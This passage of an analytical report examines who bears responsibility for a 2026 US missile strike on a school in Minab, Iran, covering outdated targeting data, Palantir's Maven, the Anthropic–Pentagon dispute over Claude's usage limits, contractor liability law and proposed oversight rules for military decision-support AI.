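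Saying that the institution failed can also become a way of blaming nobody. Crootof partly avoids this by naming Hegseth and the policies he scrapped. Filler demands that identifiable people answer for design compromises. Meeting that demand would also mean identifying whoever kept the analysts' notes apart from the targeting database and whoever decided that 1,000 targets could be ready in days.

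### What each contributor could have changed

Nobody has publicly identified the analysts who made the notes in 2019, the managers of the database or the officer who approved this target, so the table describes roles. The third column covers only what has become public, and some people may have been disciplined confidentially.

| Contributor | What they could have known and changed | Consequence by late November 2026 |
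|---|---|---|
| Analysts who noticed the changes in 2019 | Knew that the site had changed. Could have pressed for a correction to the main database, if they had a way to do so | None announced |
| Managers of the targeting database | Could have learned of the change from satellite images or from the analysts. Could have corrected the entry, set a date for reviewing it, or linked the two systems | None announced, though investigators examined the failure to update the entry |
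| Central Command's planners | Could have seen how old the intelligence was and, if CNN's sources are right, received warnings about it. Could have obtained a new image or asked what Maven checked | None announced |
| Approving commander | Could have known how quickly staff had prepared the list and that few civilian-harm specialists were left. Could have postponed targets that nobody had checked recently | None announced |
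| Palantir | Knew what Maven did not check, but perhaps not that users believed otherwise. Could have built the check earlier or displayed a clear warning that there was none | No penalty announced. The company added checks |
| President Trump and Hegseth | Could have known that the schedule was tight. Hegseth knew that commanders wanted to keep the civilian-harm programme. Could have allowed more time and kept the staff | Criticism in Congress, and articles of impeachment against Hegseth |

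The analysts who made the notes seem least to blame. They noticed and recorded what everyone else missed, and they may have reasonably assumed that their notes would reach whoever needed them. They would be more to blame if they knew that the targeting database did not draw on their system and that the old label could lead to an attack.

The case against the database's managers is stronger, because keeping it accurate was their job and they had years to do it. A database of this size will always contain some old entries, so one bad entry does not prove carelessness. Failing to mark the entries that nobody had reviewed recently would be harder to defend. If the database had shown the date of each entry's last review, a planner could have seen in seconds which entries were old.

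Planners had less time, and it would be unfair to blame them for relying on Maven if their superiors had told them it would catch outdated intelligence. Someone on the staff should still have checked this before the war. Holbrook's volunteers had no way to learn that their robot adviser was worthless, but Central Command could have entered a few sites with deliberately outdated records into Maven to see whether it caught them.

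The commander could not be expected to know about a note in a system that did not supply the targeting database, but she should have asked how old the evidence was for targets that posed no immediate threat. Because the strike was planned days in advance, she had far more control than Captain Rogers had in the last minutes before he fired on Flight 655. If her superiors insisted on a particular number of targets, they share the blame for her not asking, but so far no public evidence shows that they did.

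Trump and Hegseth were furthest from the school and had the most power over the conditions in which others worked. They may never have heard of Minab before the strike, but their responsibility does not depend on that, because they could foresee that less time and fewer reviewers would mean more mistakes somewhere. Hegseth had also heard from the commanders. Like anyone who removes a safety check, he could not have known which mistake would get through.

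International Business Times reports one consequence for Maven. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a March memo that the system would become an official "program of record", which would give it a settled place in the military's plans. The change was due by the end of September 2026.

### Was it a war crime?

The UN fact-finding mission reported at about the same time as Bloomberg. According to Hindustan Times, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The finding covered the Minab strike and another in February, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report does not bind any state.

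Under the law of war, an attack is indiscriminate if, among other things, the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. That description fits pellets spread over a neighbourhood more obviously than two precise missiles aimed at one building. To apply it to Minab, a lawyer would have to argue that attackers who made so little effort to find out what the building was had not really directed the missiles at a military objective. The United States would presumably answer that the planners did aim at a military objective but were mistaken about what stood there.

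The dispute is then about state of mind. The Asser Institute argues that the failure to take precautions was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the planners either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Crootof writes that nobody should be criminally liable if nobody acted wilfully, and treats Minab as a preventable accident.

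The evidence so far does not justify the Asser Institute's inference. A risk that is obvious to an outsider who has seen the satellite images may not have occurred to a planner with hundreds of other files. The warnings that CNN reported would make the institute's case much stronger, because someone who knew the intelligence was years out of date and approved the strike anyway might be reckless. Courts disagree, however, about whether recklessness is enough. The International Criminal Court could take up the strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the matter, and the United States could veto a referral.

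It is easier to hold the United States responsible as a state than to convict an individual. A criminal court cannot attribute what an analyst knew in 2019 to a commander who made a decision in 2026, but both worked for the same government. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and it can hardly argue that it could not feasibly have discovered the school when its own analysts had noticed the changes seven years earlier.

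Crootof sees a different gap in the law. Victims are not guaranteed compensation even when a court convicts an individual or a state accepts responsibility, and the law provides no remedy at all for accidents. She proposes mechanisms that would pay civilians for accidental harm. The families would receive some recognition without having to prove anyone's intent, and armed forces would have a financial reason to prevent mistakes. This incentive may be weak for a government that, by the Pentagon's estimate, had spent $48 billion on operations and munitions in the war.

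### The unpublished report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. A few days later, Hegseth said publicly that the military was investigating and never targeted civilians, and a Central Command official declined to comment, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US*. By 11 March, anonymous sources had told Ali and Stewart (2026) of Reuters that outdated targeting data might be to blame.

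One of the Pentagon's two ways of finding out what had happened was its routine assessment of bomb damage. According to a CNN report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), officials finished the first two phases within a week, confirming that US forces had hit the school, but never authorised the third. In that phase the Defense Intelligence Agency normally examines all the available information, and here it would have looked for the causes of the error. One of CNN's sources said that Central Command had blocked anyone from looking into it.

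The other was an investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July Trump said he did not believe anyone would ever be able to determine what had happened. Officials later told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, which is difficult to reconcile with Trump's statement.

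In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Straits Times carried the story as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, with the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was continuing and there were "no updates to announce at this time". More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth that month about civilian deaths in Iran, and both chambers of Congress were considering provisions that would force him to hand over the report. Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm the same week, with technical experts and foreign allies.

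The elections passed without publication. On 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike. Hegseth had stopped holding press conferences on the war after early May. His department had also refused to let senators from both parties visit American bases in the region, leaving Congress more dependent on what the Pentagon chose to tell it. Negotiators on the annual defence bill were arguing over whether to restrict his travel spending until he gave more details about the war, according to London Loves Business' *‘Shield Trump, abandon Ukraine’*.

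Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth in November. According to Mehr, Massie accused Hegseth of systematically dismantling rules meant to protect civilians and said this had led to the deaths in Minab. Trump called Massie a loser and said Hegseth deserved praise.

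## Palantir, Anthropic and the responsibility of suppliers

After the Minab strike, Palantir denied responsibility for the data in Maven. Anthropic, whose language model Claude is part of Maven, had already spent months trying to limit how the US military could use Claude. On 27 February 2026, the day before the strike, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using it. The lawsuits that followed made public the emails, usage terms and testing arrangements behind a piece of military software.

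The dispute mixed up who may decide what a system is used for, who knows how reliable it is, and who is harmed when it fails. A government can be entitled to choose a use while knowing less than the supplier about whether the system can handle it. A failure may then harm people who had no part in choosing the use or assessing the system.

### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

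Neither limit covered decision support. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company was proud to support. Its limit on weapons applied only to fully autonomous ones. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, its officers could still have used Claude to prepare the target list for Iran. But the arguments on each side would apply equally to a supplier that wanted to limit target nominations.

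Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is currently legal. He accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to power them. He offered joint research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Tests can check a claim about reliability, and a supplier is well placed to make one. The objection to surveillance is mostly a political judgement, on which a software company has no special authority.

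The Pentagon objected to the restrictions on principle. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential in the other.

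The Pentagon's most serious worry concerned what might happen during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack cannot wait for such a call. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any restrictions beyond its usage policy. Both sides may have been describing the same offer, because a company that offers exceptions in order to be flexible also makes itself part of the decision. A flat ban agreed in advance would have given Anthropic no role during operations.

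### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal papers under two different laws on 3 March. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, winning one case and losing the other.

The first law, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin set aside the designation under this law on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also kept negotiating the contract after Hegseth signed the designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

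The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Anthropic's designation under it by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks amounted to manipulating it. An Associated Press story carried by myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage" and should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. Otherwise, she argued, the government could blacklist any contractor that openly enforced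 a restriction it disliked.

Every developer trains its models to do some things and not others, so the majority's definition could cover all of Anthropic's competitors too. The National Law Review suggests it could even cover a company that sends out ordinary software updates. The Pentagon reasonably fears refusals it does not know about, because an officer might discover one during a battle. Open contract terms don't pose that danger. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the company's training of the model, possible updates and some past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

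On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Unless it overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

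### What each side knows and controls

Lin's account of how the Pentagon received Claude shows that the company had much less control than the word "veto" suggests.

| | What it can do | How it worked with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Give the supplier a say over what the military does with the system | Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically or see the Pentagon's prompts |
| Tests | Tell the military how reliable the system is | The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each model before use. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests |
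| Warnings | Tell the military about weaknesses the supplier has found | Amodei explained by email why he thought Claude was unsafe for the two uses |
| Updates | Let the supplier change how the system behaves | Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery. It had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using |

Anthropic, which built Claude, knew how its models tended to fail but could not see what officers asked them to do. The Pentagon knew the tasks, so the two would have had to share what they knew to find out whether Claude could, for example, summarise old intelligence reports without dropping their dates.

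Frequent model replacement makes this harder, because test results for one model may not hold for the next. Hegseth's strategy requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. To be 95% confident that a model omits a date less than once in 1,000 summaries, an army would need to check about 3,000 test summaries and find no such error. If each check takes 20 minutes, ten analysts working ten hours a day would need ten working days. That fits within the 30 days, but it tests for only one kind of mistake, and the analysts would have to start again with the next model.

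Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He is entitled to make that choice, but if his department skips a test that would have exposed a fault, it cannot fairly blame the supplier alone.

A supplier's warning also shifts responsibility to the military, which can no longer claim it didn't know about the weakness. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. The answer depends partly on what the supplier told the people using the system, and a warning deep in a contract is little help to analysts who have never seen it.

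### Who pays for a failure

In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes a Pentagon official as saying that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This leaves open whether the company that made the software is also responsible. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified from product liability, so taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. That is roughly the result, though several different rules produce it.

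One is the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea during training, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

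1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment met them; and
3. the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court included the third condition so that manufacturers would have no reason to hide risks. The defence suits custom-built software better than a general-purpose language model. The court said that if the government had ordered a stock helicopter by model number, nobody could say it had an interest in the hatch's design. A company that sold the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else could face that objection.

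Suppliers have broader protection when their equipment is used in combat. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in *Koohi v. United States* in 1992. Congress has kept the government immune from claims over combat in wartime, and the court reasoned that letting the families sue the manufacturers would create a duty of care that Congress had meant to exclude. The court barred the claims even though the crew had shot down the airliner by mistake. Under this reasoning, a company could fail to give the warning that *Boyle* requires and still not be liable to the victims.

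Indemnity differs from immunity in that someone else pays what the company owes. A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, lets the Pentagon promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks, but the promise must be in the contract. Taxpayers would then pay a victim who won in court, whereas immunity would leave the victim with nothing from the company.

Without protection from lawsuits, suppliers might charge the military much more or refuse to sell to it, and judges might have to decide whether officers had fought a battle sensibly. But if suppliers are protected, the families in Minab would also struggle to sue the US government, which is immune from most negligence claims over events abroad. They would then receive no compensation for harm caused by a faulty system unless Washington chose to pay it.

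### When selling becomes a crime

Prosecutors can charge a company's staff despite the protections that apply in civil cases. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide, to Auschwitz. The prosecution had to prove that the SS had used the gas to kill people and that the men knew it. The court sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over the sales. As in the Nuremberg rulings on staff officers, the court distinguished between defendants by whether they had any power over the crime.

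International courts differ on what a supplier's employee must intend or know to be guilty of helping a crime. The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute requires an accomplice to help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A salesperson who only wants the money might lack that purpose. The UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda generally asked whether the accused knew that their actions would assist a crime. Another part of the Rome Statute covers people who knowingly contribute to a group's criminal plan.

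Like the analyst in the warehouse case, a supplier's engineer generally cannot be an accomplice to a commander's honest mistake. But the engineer would be in real danger of prosecution if they kept improving the software for officers they knew were deliberately using it to find civilians to kill.

### Two suppliers

Suppose the software in the warehouse case came from a company that had no access to the army's intelligence reports. The company could not have known that the March report was out of date, so it is not to blame for the bad data. But it is responsible for a fault in the program's design, which left the report's date out of the summary when that was the one detail that would have revealed the problem.

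Now suppose one of the company's trainers notices that analysts have stopped checking dates because they wrongly believe the software flags old reports. The trainer tells a manager, who says nothing to the army because the contract is up for renewal. This company deserves much more blame, because it knew about the danger and could have reduced it with an email. The army was careless not to test its assumption, but that does not excuse the company's silence.

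The law would treat the two companies more alike than that. The second company would probably lose the *Boyle* defence if the army did not know of the danger, but a court that followed *Koohi* would still dismiss a claim by the workers' families. Its manager would not be an accomplice to a war crime if the commander had made an honest mistake. The army could end the contract, and the government could sue the company for fraud if it had lied about the check to get paid, but neither would compensate the families.

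The *Boyle* test requires manufacturers to warn only about dangers they actually know of, so a company that never asks how officers use its product has less to disclose. Keeping suppliers away from classified prompts protects military secrets, but it also means they may never learn about this kind of misplaced trust.

### Should companies set limits on armies?

One argument against letting suppliers decide how the military uses their software is that voters cannot remove the head of a company as they can a government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, what an army could do would depend on whose products it had bought. Amodei accepts much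 of this. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an interviewer it was not tenable in the long run for a private company to decide these issues, and that Congress must set the limits.

Congress has mostly not done so, however. Lyngaas reports that US law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. "Any lawful use" therefore leaves most of the decisions to the Pentagon itself, which weakens the argument that the clause is justified because elected governments should decide.

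The government's right to decide also doesn't oblige any one company to sell. A city may choose where to put a bridge, but an engineer who knows the design will not hold should refuse to sign it off. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and by May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight of them on classified systems. Anthropic's refusal was therefore a weak veto. Suddenly withdrawing Claude in the middle of a war would have been closer to a real one, since the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace it, but Amodei offered to keep providing the model during the transition.

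Crootof sees the dispute as a contractor, Anthropic, telling the Pentagon that its product was unfit for a purpose. Contractors usually gain from exaggerating what their products can do, so she thinks the Pentagon should have believed Anthropic. This is a good argument about autonomous weapons, though a company can also win customers by refusing military work. Testing the claim would have been better than trusting or punishing Anthropic. Crootof herself does not want to rely on private companies to prevent misuse.

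A supplier that knows its tool is unfit for a use should at least say so. An "any lawful use" clause prevents the supplier from forbidding the use, but the supplier can still warn that the tool will do the job badly. Warning is usually better than withholding the tool because it leaves the decision with the government. Withholding the tool is justified when the likely harm is grave and the supplier has good reason to think the military will ignore the warning.

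MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the D.C. Circuit that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. Their argument is about restrictions, but suppliers may also become nervous about giving public warnings. Michael's memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the ban to the contract dispute rather than the company's public statements. Until the courts settle the matter, a supplier that finds a fault may prefer to report it privately. A private report is enough if the Pentagon acts on it, but otherwise the public may learn of the warning only after people have died.

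## Rules and proposals that assign responsibility before an attack

A supplier's warning does little good unless someone in the armed forces is responsible for acting on it. Rules can assign that responsibility in advance, while there is still time to test a program or correct a record. But governments wrote many existing rules for weapons, and those rules often don't cover software that only gives advice.

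### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The main American rule on autonomy in war is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to test them realistically, use data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and design displays that trained operators can readily understand. With some exceptions, mostly for defensive systems, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

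The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it covers software only if the software is part of a weapon system. Its glossary lists finding possible targets and pointing them out to an operator as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the computer in a Patriot battery is covered. A headquarters platform such as Maven, which helps people draw up a list of targets for others to attack, appears not to be. The same appears true of a target database, a program that estimates civilian deaths, or a language model that summarises reports. If an error in one of these leads an officer to select the wrong building, a missile that hits that building can still comply fully with the directive.

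Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders don't fit clearly into the categories of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, agreed that the policy needed updating.

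Weaker rules do cover advisory software. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI in 2020, and a 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including continuous monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or help with tactical decisions. Officials from four projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But Alissa Czyz, who directed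 the review, also pointed to a weakness in the tenets themselves, which are in a memo and so have less force than a department instruction.

### What changed in 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 pushed the department to adopt AI faster. On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated directive appears to have become public by early December. In a letter about the update, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. The answer would show whether the Pentagon plans to extend the directive to decision support.

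Trump's memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for respecting free speech, privacy and the other civil liberties of Americans. The phrase does not assign blame for a bad strike, and the paragraph it appears in does not mention foreign civilians.

The memorandum also cancelled a Biden-era one, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. That guidance barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained people oversaw the estimates and were clearly accountable for them. Trump ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, so a similar rule may exist in secret, but the public could not hold the Pentagon to a rule it cannot see.

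### International and British texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly includes decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and train staff to guard against automation bias. In 2024 the endorsing states set up three working groups, and Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability. That group lets governments compare their practices but has no power to investigate a strike.

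Support for such texts has become less certain. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the document from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the principles, which affirm human responsibility and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, by 159 votes to two. The resolution affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a system's life and asked states for their views.

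The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to have enough time to make the legal judgements themselves, and it favours legal review of decision-support software. Its recommendations are closer to a working procedure than the summit texts, but they do not bind states.

British rules assign more of the work to particular people. Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 that covers all military AI, requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and senior officials or ministers must approve the riskiest projects. An essay in War on the Rocks explains that British targeting doctrine also separates legal advice from policy advice. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Having a policy adviser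 makes a commander less likely to take "no legal objection" as encouragement to strike.

| Instrument | Covers decision support? | Who has to do what | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | Developers test the weapon, and senior officials approve most autonomous ones | Officials can refuse approval |
| Pentagon's 2021 memo | Yes | Project teams follow six tenets | No set penalty |
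| Political Declaration | Yes | States review, oversee, test and train | No legal consequence |
| A Coruña principles | Yes | States keep humans responsible and assess risks | No legal consequence |
| UN resolution of 2024 | Yes | States apply existing law and submit views | None of its own, though breaking the existing law has consequences |
| British JSP 936 | Yes | A named officer oversees AI, and teams assess its risks | Officials or ministers can refuse approval |
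| Red Cross recommendations | Yes | States preserve human judgement and review software | No legal consequence |

None of these rules and proposals gives any rights to the family of someone killed in a strike. The American and British directives can stop a project, which the international texts cannot, but each government enforces its directive on itself.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to the notice, its subjects included decision-support systems, accountability and the protection of civilians. The five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The commission cannot write legislation, so the hearing had no direct effect on the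 law.

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Pressing an approval button does not prove that the person saw the relevant evidence, had time to think about it, or could have refused without trouble. By the Israeli officers' own account, the men who reviewed names from Lavender gave this kind of approval, spending 20 seconds on each name.

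An armed force that wanted to prove control would need other evidence. Suppose independent tests show that 100 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers reject only five. They have missed at least 95 errors. A higher rejection rate might only mean that they were rejecting correct nominations, so the force would have to keep the rejected nominations and check how many were wrong.

### Named owners

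One practical proposal would make an identifiable person responsible for each data set, test and approval. The owner of a target database would give every entry a review date, after which planners could not nominate the site until someone had checked it again. The person who tested the software would sign a statement of what it can and cannot do, including whether it flags old intelligence. Whoever approved it would sign for the conditions under which staff may use it.

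If a database has 20,000 entries and each takes half an hour to review every two years, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. Difficult sites would take longer, but even ten times that work would be a small burden for a large military. If an entry expired just before an operation, the commander could be allowed to override the expiry date, but would have to do so knowingly and sign for the decision.

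Named owners could also become what Elish calls moral crumple zones, people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A database owner who has no staff and cannot suspend an entry is mainly someone to punish. Owners therefore need a budget and the authority to block the use of what they are responsible for.

In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo that uses named owners for the opposite purpose, to speed up approval of equipment for stopping hostile drones. Every approval hurdle must have an owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This makes officials answer for delay, which may be right for defences against incoming drones because troops can die waiting for them. If an army applied the same rule to target nominations, and only refusals needed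 a signed reason, approving a target would become easier than refusing it.

### Records of what was recommended and rejected

A useful record would preserve the nomination as the reviewer saw it, the sources with their dates, the software version, and the score threshold. It would also show which documents the reviewer opened, for how long, and what the reviewer decided. The version matters because the Pentagon now replaces models so often that investigators may otherwise test a different model from the one the reviewer used.

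The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the systems it covers to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also require the Pentagon to keep a central repository of failures and near misses. Recording the "logic" of a language model is difficult because the model can give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. A record of the information the model received is more reliable evidence than its explanation.

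Since September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required its software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The teams also remain fully accountable for code that AI writes. The instruction does not cover target nominations, so an investigator could more easily learn which model helped write a targeting program than which model recommended a target.

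People who know that an investigator may read the log will start to write for the investigator. They may open every document for two seconds, choose a stock reason from a menu, and voice their doubts only off the record. Automatic logging removes some of the paperwork but not the motive to protect oneself. A better approach is to promise confidentiality, as a US military safety board can do for witnesses after an aircraft accident. The board tries to learn the cause, while a separate investigation gathers evidence for discipline or lawsuits. Targeting staff could report near misses under the same kind of promise. Some defensive behaviour would remain, but even a log affected by it would be better than relying only on the officers' memories.

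### Time and authority to refuse

Reviewers also need enough time to find a mistake and enough authority to act on it. An army could cap how many nominations one person reviews in a shift, stop measuring performance by the number of approvals, and let any reviewer send a target back. A commander who disagreed could overrule the reviewer in writing.

The essay in War on the Rocks objects that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, and concludes that armies must redesign human oversight because the present kind cannot keep up. But the figure assumes that strikes are reviewed one at a time. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each strike, and planners can review fixed sites days or weeks in advance. The objection is much stronger for moving targets, which may be lost if review takes an hour, and for troops under fire, who cannot wait for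 a second opinion. A force could set different minimum times for these situations. A government that wants real review has to accept that some legitimate targets would still escape.

The essay also proposes a second AI program that looks for legal, ethical and strategic reasons to reject each of the first program's recommendations. This could save reviewers a lot of time. But if both programs read the same database, the second would probably miss a false record, so it would need its own sources, such as recent satellite images. Staff might also become less careful because they assume the second program has checked everything, as some at Central Command apparently did with Maven.

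### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes decision-support software. It is reasonable to call software part of an army's method of warfare if it affects whom the army attacks. But staff officers also use maps and spreadsheets, and nobody expects a legal review of each one. A workable rule would be to review any software whose output could change whether an attack happens or what it hits.

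The reviewers would have to ask whether officers can still make the judgements the law requires of them. In the warehouse case, the reviewers could have tested the program on a few old reports and noticed that its summaries dropped the dates. The army could then have refused to use the summaries until the supplier fixed them. This kind of review examines the software, not each later target, so it would not replace the lawyer who reads the folder.

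The main obstacle is secrecy, because governments classify how their targeting software works. They have some justification, since an enemy who knew the software's weaknesses could exploit them. Lawyers and testers with security clearance can still examine it, and a government could publish the questions they ask and the number of systems they reject without revealing how the software works. This would only partly solve the problem, because outsiders would have to trust the reviewers' verdict.

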